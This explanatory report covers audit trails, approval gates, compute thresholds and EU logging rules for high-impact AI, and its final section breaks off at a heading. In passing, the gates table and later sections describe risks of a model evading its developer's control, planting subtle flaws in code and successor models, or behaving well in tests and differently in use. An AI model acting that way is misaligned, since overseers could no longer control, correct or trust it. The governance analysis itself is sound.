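# Audit Trails and Public Approval for High-Impact AI Systems

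## What audit trails and public approval are, and how they depend on each other

An audit trail is a chronological record of events and decisions that an organisation keeps so that an outsider can later reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. Public approval is permission that a regulator, court, legislature or electorate must give before a step in developing or using a system can go ahead. Accountants have long kept trails of who moved which money, and governments have long required permission before a company sells a new drug or carries passengers in a new design of aircraft. Lawmakers and researchers now want to apply both ideas to high-impact AI systems, meaning systems whose failure or misuse could harm many people, or that are used in decisions about people's rights, safety or livelihood. Many of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models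 of their time, which laws usually identify by the computing power used to train them or by the developer's revenue.

Audit trails and public approval are each weak without the other. A public body deciding whether to approve a model needs to know what the developer did, and the developer holds nearly all of that information. Even a perfect audit trail doesn't constrain the developer unless someone has the authority to act on it.

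### Logs, trails, audits and gates

Audit trails are built from logs, which NIST, the US standards body, defines as records of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. An AI service might automatically write one line for each prompt, each answer and each call the model makes to outside software. NIST's entry for *audit trail* sets a stricter standard, requiring a record sufficient for someone to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events behind a transaction, from its start to its result. A company can store an enormous volume of logs without meeting that standard.

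Human decisions are the part of the record that usually goes missing. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a tamper-evident trail, in which a later reader can detect changes or deletions, for the kind of model behind today's chatbots. The trail puts technical events in one sequence with human decisions: approvals, waivers of the normal controls, and attestations (formal statements that, say, the training data carries the right licences). Each decision entry names its owner and gives the reason, the model or dataset it applies to and any conditions. The paper gives the example of an imagined bank whose mortgage assistant recommends a product that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. A log of the conversation would show what the assistant told the customer, but not who had approved that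 version for release or whether someone had authorised an emergency change to it. In many organisations, according to the paper, those facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly criticizes the logs that European law will require. Logs of inputs, outputs and errors can all be in order even when the failure lies in how people and the system shared the work, for instance because nobody was clear about who should check the output.

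Evaluations and audits both use these records, and people often confuse the two. In an evaluation, someone gives a model tasks and measures what it can do or tends to do. In an audit, someone examines an organisation's records, systems and conduct against stated criteria. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also discover that the company evaluated a different version from the one it released, which more testing of the wrong version would not reveal.

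An approval gate is a step, such as starting training or releasing a model, that a developer may not take until a named party has agreed. Ojewale and colleagues show that the gate can be a simple rule in software. A stricter version of their record format, for high-risk uses, could require an approval entry covering a deployment before any entry that marks the deployment as complete. This rule works even if the approver is the developer's own manager, so the gate becomes public only when the law gives the power to approve to someone outside the developer's organization.

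### The comparison with aviation

Aviation assigns these functions to different parties, which makes them easier to distinguish. *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*, from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the two recorders that large commercial aircraft carry. One stores the crew's voices and other cockpit sounds. The other monitors at least 88 parameters on newly built aircraft, including altitude, airspeed and heading. Together they provide a good log, but it doesn't show who designed the wing or who signed for last month's repair.

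In aviation, the accident investigation serves as the review. ICAO's *Accident Investigation*, a fact sheet from the UN's aviation agency, explains that when a foreign aircraft has a serious accident, the state where it happened opens the inquiry. The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture may each send a representative, and the investigating state must publish a final report, within twelve months if possible. Investigators treat the recorders as one tool among many. Ojewale and colleagues concede the same limit for AI, where a trail can establish the order of events but cannot by itself establish that one caused another. Aviation investigators also do not punish anyone or ground fleets. Investigations under the international rules exist only to prevent further accidents, and Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* says that they do not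 apportion blame or liability.

In aviation, the type certificate is the public approval. *How it Works* (2026), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, describes the procedure. The FAA decides which rules a design has to meet. The manufacturer then drafts a plan for showing compliance with each rule, supplies engineering data and flies the tests, while the FAA judges the plan, inspects the prototypes and oversees the flights. Because the applicant produces much of the evidence, the approval is only as good as the regulator's ability to check it. A type certificate covers only the design, and a production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build to that design every time. The textbook *Airworthiness* adds that operating an aircraft also requires an airworthiness certificate. With an AI model, it is easy to treat the release date as settling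 all three equivalent questions: whether the design is sound, whether the version now running is the one that testers examined, and whether a particular hospital may use it.

The comparison with flight recorders makes AI audit trails look more independent than they are. After a crash, investigators take the recorders to a government laboratory, whereas an AI company's records normally stay on its own computers. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails shift the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to developers and deployers, and that this does not settle who controls access to the logs.

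### Three kinds of approval

People use "approval" for acts that differ greatly in importance. In minor cases, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may ask its user to confirm before it deletes a file or spends money. The user answers in seconds, and the answer covers one action.

A company signs off on a release when a manager or risk committee agrees that a model may go to customers. That decision covers a whole product, perhaps with conditions, and the people making it may know the system better than anyone else. But they work for the seller, and they can reverse their decision whenever the company likes.

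In public approval, a body independent of the developer decides whether to permit a system on behalf of people who may never have chosen to use it, and the developer must obey a refusal. This is still rare for AI, so evidence about how it might work has to come partly from user confirmations and company sign-offs. It also matters for regulators whether people read what they approve when requests come quickly, and whether a committee ever refuses when a launch date is close. But these smaller approvals cannot replace public approval, because a user who lets an agent delete a file consents only for themselves, and a company's signature shows only what the company decided.

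### From record to enforcement

Drawing on earlier research, Ojewale and colleagues write that accountability requires identifiable actors, some way to question them, the possibility of consequences, and records that make actions and their justifications traceable. In practice, this means keeping a record, reviewing it, making a decision, and then enforcing that decision.

Suppose a company wants to sell an ambulance service a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and a health regulator must approve it first. The company has kept no audit trail, but it submits a report in which the system ranks calls as well as experienced dispatchers do. The regulator cannot tell whether the company tested the same version it is selling, or how many worse results it discarded. The regulator can still approve the system, but it would be relying on the company's word.

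Now suppose the company keeps a complete trail but nobody outside reads it. In March an engineer changes the system's instructions, and it begins to rank callers with strong accents too low. The trail records every one of those calls, but nobody corrects the ranking. An external auditor would soon find the March change. However, if she can report only to the company, it can ignore her. A regulator with the power to decide could order the company to restore the earlier version. To enforce that order, the regulator would need a penalty that makes disobeying worse for the company than complying, and would need the trail to check which version is answering calls.

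Records can matter even without a formal decision-maker. The company's engineers might spot the problem themselves, a bereaved family might sue, or a journalist might obtain the data. Ojewale and colleagues point out that outside audits and investigative reporting have exposed much of the known discrimination by deployed AI systems. But these routes depend on luck and access. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future field experiments to test whether developers behave more carefully simply because a trail exists.

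In one case from aircraft manufacturing, a missing record led to a missed inspection. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through 14,830 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Investigators found that the four bolts securing the plug had been missing before the accident, according to NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Boeing workers had opened the plug four months earlier for a rivet repair without creating the required document, so nobody did a quality inspection after it was closed. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Releases Final Report on Alaska Door Plug Blowout* reports that Boeing also did not document who had done the work. The record was incomplete, meaning that it lacked an event it should have contained, and protection against tampering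 would not have supplied the missing entry.

The second failure was at the regulator, the FAA. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause, because the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with the same parts-removal process. The FAA had the authority to act. Among other remedies, the NTSB told it to keep its own surveillance and audit records for longer than five years and to give its inspectors access to them. Reviewers need their own audit trail to see when a fault recurs from one year to the next.

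### Who does what

In EU law, the provider is the party that develops a system or places it on the market, and it writes most of the early record. The deployer uses the system under its own authority and sees how it behaves with real patients, customers or callers. An external auditor examines the developer's records, systems and conduct against stated criteria. A regulator applies the law, which may include granting permission and punishing breaches. An AI safety institute is a government body that supplies technical expertise. Under the Australian plan described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the rules and the institute would advise it. A court hears challenges to official decisions and in some designs makes the decision itself. The public carries much of the risk and acts mainly through elections.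 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll at the US midterms said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

Two American proposals from November 2026 arrange these actors differently. California's Government Operations Agency wants licensed independent verifiers to assess frontier developers continuously and pass unredacted findings to the state. On compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, officials could issue a stop order, a binding instruction to suspend a model, which would take effect immediately while the developer went to court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the state has no such power today and that the legislature would have to create it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill under which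 the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. It could do so only over a near-term risk of very large harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Both designs contain all four links, but they differ on who should bear the consequences of delay when the evidence is uncertain.

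### Where things stand in December 2026

No large jurisdiction yet runs the whole chain for AI. The EU has enacted a requirement that high-risk systems allow automatic logging over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*), but it does not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). US states have mostly chosen disclosure. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). Federal review of new American models before release is officially voluntary, although Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The government had not published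 the framework when he wrote in October. China requires providers to register generative AI services offered to the public.

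## Deciding which systems and which decisions are covered

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves molecules, and pharmacies sell the same molecule that went through the trials. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, treat having an identifiable thing to approve as a condition for any approval system. They doubt that frontier AI meets it, because so many people along the supply chain can modify a model. An approval law for AI therefore has to define which systems it covers, and then which steps in a system's life need permission. Legislators have tried four criteria for coverage: what the system is for, how much computing went into training it, how big its developer is, and what tests show it can do.

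### Intended use

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose. An annex lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service would count as high-risk, as would AI that serves as a safety component in certain products the EU already regulates, such as lifts.

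Of the four criteria, use is the most directly related to harm. Someone whose call goes to the bottom of the queue is harmed equally whether a frontier model or a much smaller program put it there, but a compute threshold would exclude the smaller program.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. A provider can sell a chatbot as a writing assistant, and a recruiter can then use it to rank two hundred CVs. Under the Act, whoever puts a system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so the recruiter's employer would be responsible for them. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that deployers often lack the expertise and access to proprietary information needed for rigorous testing. A provider can also conclude that its product poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow procedural task within a listed area, provided the product does not profile people. A list of uses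 is also poorly suited to covering a model that helps someone make a weapon, because providers don't market models for that purpose.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules until someone significantly changes their design, which gives companies a reason to release systems before the rules start and put off major design changes.

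### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's frontier-model law, requires officials who review the definitions each year to consider whether developers can apply them before training and whether outsiders can verify them. Compute does well on both criteria. Large runs need large data centres, so the companies that rent out the machines may notice a run that the developer has not reported.

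The two best-known compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to pose systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

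A common approximation allows six operations for each parameter and each training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. About two of the six operations go on running the text through the model and four on working out how to adjust it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

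That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and 36% of California's. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but California would not count it as a frontier model. To cross California's threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or use another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in later training.

The formula should count only the parameters that are active for any one token, which in many large models are a fraction of the total. If 40 billion of the 400 billion were active at a time, the result would drop to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds, and the company could still advertise a 400-billion-parameter model. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include one estimation method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture. An inspector with both sets of records could check one estimate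 against the other.

Developers can keep a capable model below a compute threshold in several ways. One is distillation, in which a small student model learns from the answers of a large teacher model. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of such answers takes 9 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, although much of the student's skill comes from the teacher's training. California's definition counts later work on "a preceding foundation model", but that phrase does not clearly include a teacher whose answers the student only imitated.

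A company could also try to stay below a compute threshold by splitting the work. Both laws add up successive training runs on one model, but a company could train five specialist models at 8 × 10²⁴ operations each and write a program that sends every question to the right one. Each specialist is below the EU threshold, but together they took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so whether the package crosses the threshold depends on whether the regulator treats it as one model. California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute, so a start-up that downloads and fine-tunes another company's frontier model appears to fall outside the law.

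Finally, a company can use its computing power after training, by letting a finished model work longer on each question, generating many answers and keeping the best, or running hundreds of copies together. None of this adds to the count of computation used in training. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same difficulty about scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools or lets it work in steps.

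Thresholds also become outdated. The European Commission can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed as pending in committee in September, would let a Commerce Department official raise its 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models as training runs grow. But better algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Under the bill, the official would have to consider algorithmic efficiency but could not lower the threshold in response.

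### Revenue and spending

California reserves its heavier duties for large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, largely followed the state laws' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The main argument for a size test is that it keeps regulation proportionate. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends the bill as a law for the handful of companies building the most powerful models that leaves start-ups alone. Revenue is also easy to check because accountants already audit it.

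A revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that is funded by investors and trains a dangerous model before it sells anything. The drafters in Congress seem to have noticed this. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the June draft defined large developers by $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill instead looks at both revenue and AI development spending over three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company must meet both conditions, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would still be in neither tier.

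In its findings, the California Legislature conceded the general weakness of covering companies by size: models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and may then need further legislation. Size is a poor guide to which models need review, though it is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford an external auditor.

### Measured capability

Compute and revenue are stand-ins for what a model can do, but EU law partly tests capability directly. Capability is the legal criterion in Article 51, and compute only raises a presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power is the EU's best way to cover distilled models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* starts its list with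 the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the compute, but a designation ultimately depends on whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of the models the law is aimed at.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order issued in June 2026, requires the US federal government to sort models by capability. Officials must maintain a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary and, under the order, cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

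A cyber benchmark will miss a model that is mediocre at hacking and very good at biology. Even in the field it covers, a test shows only what the testers got the model to do, and someone with better tools or a little fine-tuning may get it to do more. Carpenter and Ezell also worry that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Nobody can run the test until the model exists, which is too late to inform the decision about whether to train it.

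The criteria work better in sequence than as alternatives. Compute can determine which developers need to come forward before training, and capability tests can then determine how much scrutiny the finished model gets. Intended use matters most later, when a hospital or a bank starts using a system.

### The possible gates

A law that covers a system must also specify which steps need permission. The table lists the candidate steps in their usual order. Model weights are a model's trained parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.

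| Gate | What a refusal can still prevent | What the approver cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | All harms from the finished model, including its theft | What the model will be able to do |
| Internal use | A model evading its developer's control, or putting flaws into the company's code and its next model | How it behaves over months of real work |
| Limited testing by outsiders | Leaks through testers, and accidents on their systems | What a large and partly hostile public will try |
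| Public release | Misuse on a large scale, and bad decisions about customers | Uses that nobody has thought of |
| Release of weights | Copies that the developer can neither monitor nor recall | Who will alter the model, and how |
| Major modification | Harms that the change would add | Whether earlier test results still hold |

Requiring approval earlier in development can prevent more, but it gives the approver less evidence. Before training, a reviewer can judge the developer's security and forecasts but not the model, which is still only a plan. An order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to notify the US government before very large training runs, though they did not have to wait for an answer. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* recounts that President Trump rescinded the order at the start of his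 term.

Many proposals require approval only at release. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verma, Salha and colleagues propose a US agency that would certify systems for deployment but leave companies, universities and laboratories free to develop whatever they like, so that regulation does not slow research. Carpenter and Ezell explain that, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, a trained model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it, because someone could steal the weights. They ask whether approval should therefore also cover large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres where developers train and store regulated models.

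Theft is one of several risks that arise before release. A developer's own staff may use a model for months before any customer sees it, often with access to the company's code and computers. If the model can evade control, it can do so during this internal use. If it writes subtly flawed code, the flaws can enter the next model before a regulator knows the current one exists. Requiring approval at release also gives the company a reason to keep its most capable model internal, where it can keep profiting from the model's work without applying for approval.

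California's law shows how a definition can create this gap. It defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing and using a model. But developers must publish a transparency report only when they "deploy" a model, which means making it available to a third party for purposes other than mainly development or evaluation. A weaker rule covers internal use. Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from the public records act, and smaller frontier developers do not have to send them.

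In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would go further by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could stop activity already under way, but routine internal use would still need no permission, even though that is the earliest point at which a reviewer has a finished model to examine.

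### When an updated model counts as new

Suppose a provider updates its model every three weeks, or about 17 times a year, and each review takes 30 days. Each update would arrive before the regulator had finished reviewing the previous one. Reviewing every update would delay urgent security fixes or make the reviews a formality. If only new models needed approval, a developer could keep changing a product until it barely resembled the one approved years earlier.

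The EU's rules for general-purpose models lean heavily towards the second problem. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the guidelines as treating anything the original provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, never as a new model. Other companies become providers only if their modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as an exceptional case. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*.

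This rule spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but compute measures effort, not the change in risk. Someone can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of that amount. An approval system that used the one-third rule would let that change through without review.

American drafters look at the nature of the change instead. California requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified frontier model, and each large developer explains in its own published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. The FRONTIER Act defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is nearly circular, since its purpose is to identify which changes need assessing. It is also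 unclear whether it covers a retrained model that is much better at chemistry but reaches customers through the same product. Officials would have 180 days after enactment to write clearer criteria.

The AI Act has a more specific test for high-risk systems. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the legal requirements and the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the procedure for showing, before sale, that a system meets those requirements). The system then needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified and assessed at the outset do not count as substantial.

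The FDA has a fuller version of the same idea for medical devices that use AI. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with their applications. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. For example, a plan for software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, as long as each new version finds at least as many strokes in a fixed test set and does no worse for any age group. Training the software to look for tumours would need a new application.

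This would suit the ambulance service's call-ranking system, which has one job and a measurable error rate. It suits a general-purpose model less well, because an update meant to improve its coding may also change how it answers questions about poisons, and no short list of measurements covers everything people use it for. Carpenter and Ezell argue that evidence about AI models is also harder to pool, because findings about one version may not apply to the next, whereas the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients who all took the same drug.

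A regulator could still agree in advance which kinds of update to a frontier model may go ahead, which tests the developer must repeat each time, and which events always require fresh approval, such as new access to outside software or a result above a set level on a dangerous task. Each update should be compared with the last version the regulator approved, not last month's version. If each of 17 updates in a year raised a model's success rate on a dangerous task by two percentage points, each increase would look small, but the total rise would be 34 points.

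## What has to be recorded

A regulator can compare an update with the last approved version only if the developer kept a record of that version. The record has to include more than the weights, because a developer can also change how a model behaves by editing its instructions, giving it a new tool or switching off a filter. An investigator may also need to examine the training data to explain a bad outcome. Ojewale and colleagues therefore start their audit trail with the collection of data and continue it for as long as the system is in use. The table follows their list and adds training compute, abandoned tests and the actions of agents.

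| Stage | Events to record | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Adding, filtering or removing a source | Origin, collection method, licence, filtering rules, dataset version |
| Training | Start, saved checkpoints, end | Dataset version, code version, settings, compute used, checksum of the weights |
| Evaluation | Every test, including abandoned ones | Model version, test version, scores, what the test left out |
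| Decisions | Approvals, waivers, attestations | Who decided, reason, what the decision covers, conditions, expiry date |
| Deployment | Release, change of settings, return to an earlier version | Live version, instructions, tools, filters, user group, who may change or reverse it |
| Use | Requests, answers, tool calls | Time, live version, content or a pointer to it, permission used, result |
| Human intervention | Review, override, correction, shutdown | Who acted, what they saw, what they changed |
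| Incident | Detection, investigation, remedy | Who noticed and when, evidence consulted, decision, follow-up |

### From training data to daily use

Records of training data matter most when someone discovers a problem late. Suppose a hospital group finds that it never had the right to share 40,000 patient letters. If the developer gave every version of its dataset an identifier and recorded that identifier at the start of each training run, it can list the affected models in minutes. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can identify each checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during training. If the checksum of the model on sale differs from that of the model the testers examined, the testers examined a different model.

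Most companies build on a model that someone else trained. Their own audit trail starts with the model's name, its exact version, where they got it and what the licence allows. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so they should also log the version used for each request, if the provider discloses it.

A test score needs to be recorded with what the test covered. A call-ranking system that agrees with experienced dispatchers on 94% of test calls may have been tested only on clear recordings of native speakers. Waivers also need an expiry date, or a temporary exception for one urgent release can become normal practice.

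The hard part after release is connecting the system's output with what people did about it. Ojewale and colleagues imagine an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, and some patients then get late follow-up appointments. Investigators would need to know which version and templates were in use at each visit, and how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits. Bad drafts do no harm if doctors rewrite them, but if hundreds of doctors sign them unread, that suggests a problem with the review as well as the software.

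### One record, written out

Using the core fields that Ojewale and colleagues propose, the entry for the ambulance engineer's March change, which pushed callers with strong accents down the ranking, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| event_id | 004172 |
| timestamp | 2026-03-10T14:22:07Z |
| system | Emergency call ranking, live service |
| actor | Engineer E-118 |
| event_type | ServingConfigChanged |
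| model_id | ranker-4.2 |
| dataset_id | calls-2025-v7 |
| deployment_id | ambulance-north-01 |
| details: change | Instructions v31 replace v30; ranker now ignores words the speech recogniser marks as uncertain |
| details: reason | Background noise was producing false alarms |
| details: evaluation | Test 0881: 1,200 recorded calls, 94% agreement with dispatchers; no breakdown by accent |
| details: approval | Event 004169, duty manager; condition: review after 14 days |
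| details: reversal | Restore v30; any on-call engineer may do this |
| prev_hash, curr_hash | Codes that tie this entry to the one before |
| sig | Digital signature of the ambulance service |

An investigator who reads this entry can see a plausible cause, since a speech recogniser is likely to be less certain about unfamiliar accents. She also learns who approved the change, that nobody checked for this problem, and that she should look for a review on 24 March. If the entry had read "configuration updated", she would have known only when the change was made.

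Ojewale and colleagues wrote an open-source Python library to show that developers can produce such records with little effort. A few extra lines in a training script make it log each run's settings and results. Another component sits in front of a web service and logs every request and response. Managers type approvals, waivers and attestations into a command-line tool that writes to the same file.

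The library shows that the pieces fit into common tools, but not that a trail works in a large organisation. The paper gives no figures for how much the library slows a busy service, and its bank and hospital cases are hypothetical. Whoever installs the software has to handle confidentiality. For each request, the library stores a hash (a code computed from the text) and, optionally, a short preview. The hash can confirm that a transcript is genuine only if someone has kept the transcript elsewhere. If a manager approves a release verbally and never opens the command-line tool, the trail has no entry for that approval.

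### What European law requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for three purposes, listed on the European Commission's page for the article. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may become a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support post-market monitoring (the provider's tracking of performance after sale), and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. A company cannot meet this duty with manual documentation, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*. A separate duty to write technical documentation covers design choices.

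The Act lists minimum fields for only one class of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that picks faces out of a crowd. These logs must contain:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

Such a log would help someone the system had wrongly matched. It would be much less useful for finding out why the system missed someone it should have recognised, because the minimum doesn't include inputs that produced no match.

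Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. Both must keep them for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. When several companies run parts of one service, each may hold only part of the logs. *Right to History* (2026) raises a further problem with agents that people run on their own computers, because no provider controls those logs.

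Six months is a short time to keep records of a system's decisions. A job applicant may need a year to learn that a system rejected everyone with a gap in their CV, and by then the company may lawfully have deleted the evidence. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that providers must keep the technical documentation, which describes how the system was meant to work, for ten years. That is twenty times the six-month minimum for records of what the system did.

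The delay in the high-risk rules has created another gap. Since 2 August 2026, a person refused credit on the basis of a high-risk system's output has been able to demand that the lender explain the system's role in the decision, and providers have had to investigate the causes of serious incidents. But the duty to keep logs for credit systems starts only in December 2027. As Mahale observes, for sixteen months the Act requires companies to explain and investigate without requiring anyone to keep the logs they would need.

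Even after that date, the provider of a credit-scoring system will decide how detailed its logs are. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, suggests deriving the log from the risk assessment. The provider describes the system's purpose, lists the situations that could cause harm, works out how to detect each one, and defines the events to log. For the ambulance service, a provider who identified the risk of misranking people with accents would log the speech recogniser's confidence, the system's ranking and the dispatcher's final priority. Under this method, a provider who never thought of accents would log none of those things, so some general records, such as version, settings, output and the human decision, should be compulsory whatever the risk assessment contains.

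### The unfinished standards

The law leaves the content of the records to technical standards, which companies expected to supply the missing detail. But Mahale traced the instructions that the European Commission gave the standards bodies in June 2025 and found that the passage on record-keeping only requires them to cover everything in Article 12 of the law.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the forthcoming international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the forthcoming European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the law, but only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft. ISO then listed it as under publication,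 with up to seven weeks of production left. The European standard was further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) was a May draft, open for comment until 20 August. A companion draft on human oversight was open for comment until 7 October, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. In September, Mahale had still found no harmonised standard for the Act in the Official Journal.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes an earlier ISO draft, which gives some idea of the content. Systems would log during routine operation, during automated checks and when people intervene. Entries would include error codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. An annex offers a sample data structure, but the draft imposes no fixed format, so two companies could follow it and produce logs that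 a regulator cannot easily compare. The emphasis on errors is also a concern, because the ambulance system did not crash or produce an error code when it put callers with accents at the bottom of the queue.

### Failures between people and systems

A recruiter uses a system to rank 200 CVs. The vendor describes the system as an adviser, but she interviews the top 20 candidates and opens only four of the other 180 CVs. A normal log would contain the CVs, the scores and the model version, but it would not show that the system had in practice rejected 176 people whose CVs she never opened.

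*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes six kinds of record for such cases. The first is a change of authority, such as when the recruiter hands the shortlist over to the system. The second is the system's declared role alongside its observed one. The third is each point at which a person was supposed to check the output, and the fourth is each time someone noticed and repaired a misunderstanding. The last two are signs of whether the person and the system were working from a shared understanding, and the name of whoever was responsible for the final decision.

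There is little evidence for this scheme so far. The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. Neither example tests whether keeping these records would help a company catch more mistakes.

Lawyers may also dispute the claim that Article 12 calls for such records. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) places the requirement mainly in Article 14, on human oversight, because a log can satisfy the recording duty without helping to show that anyone could have overseen a particular decision. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats logging and oversight as separate duties. This reading fits the text better, since Article 12 mentions individual people only in its minimum logging requirements for biometric systems. The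 practical difference is small, because a company that has to prove effective oversight will need something like the six records anyway.

A log of how long each recruiter looked at each CV can also be used to monitor recruiters, and Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become an excuse to surveil workers. For most purposes it would be enough to record that a review took place and whether it changed anything, and to report reading times only as team averages.

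### Following agents from one company to another

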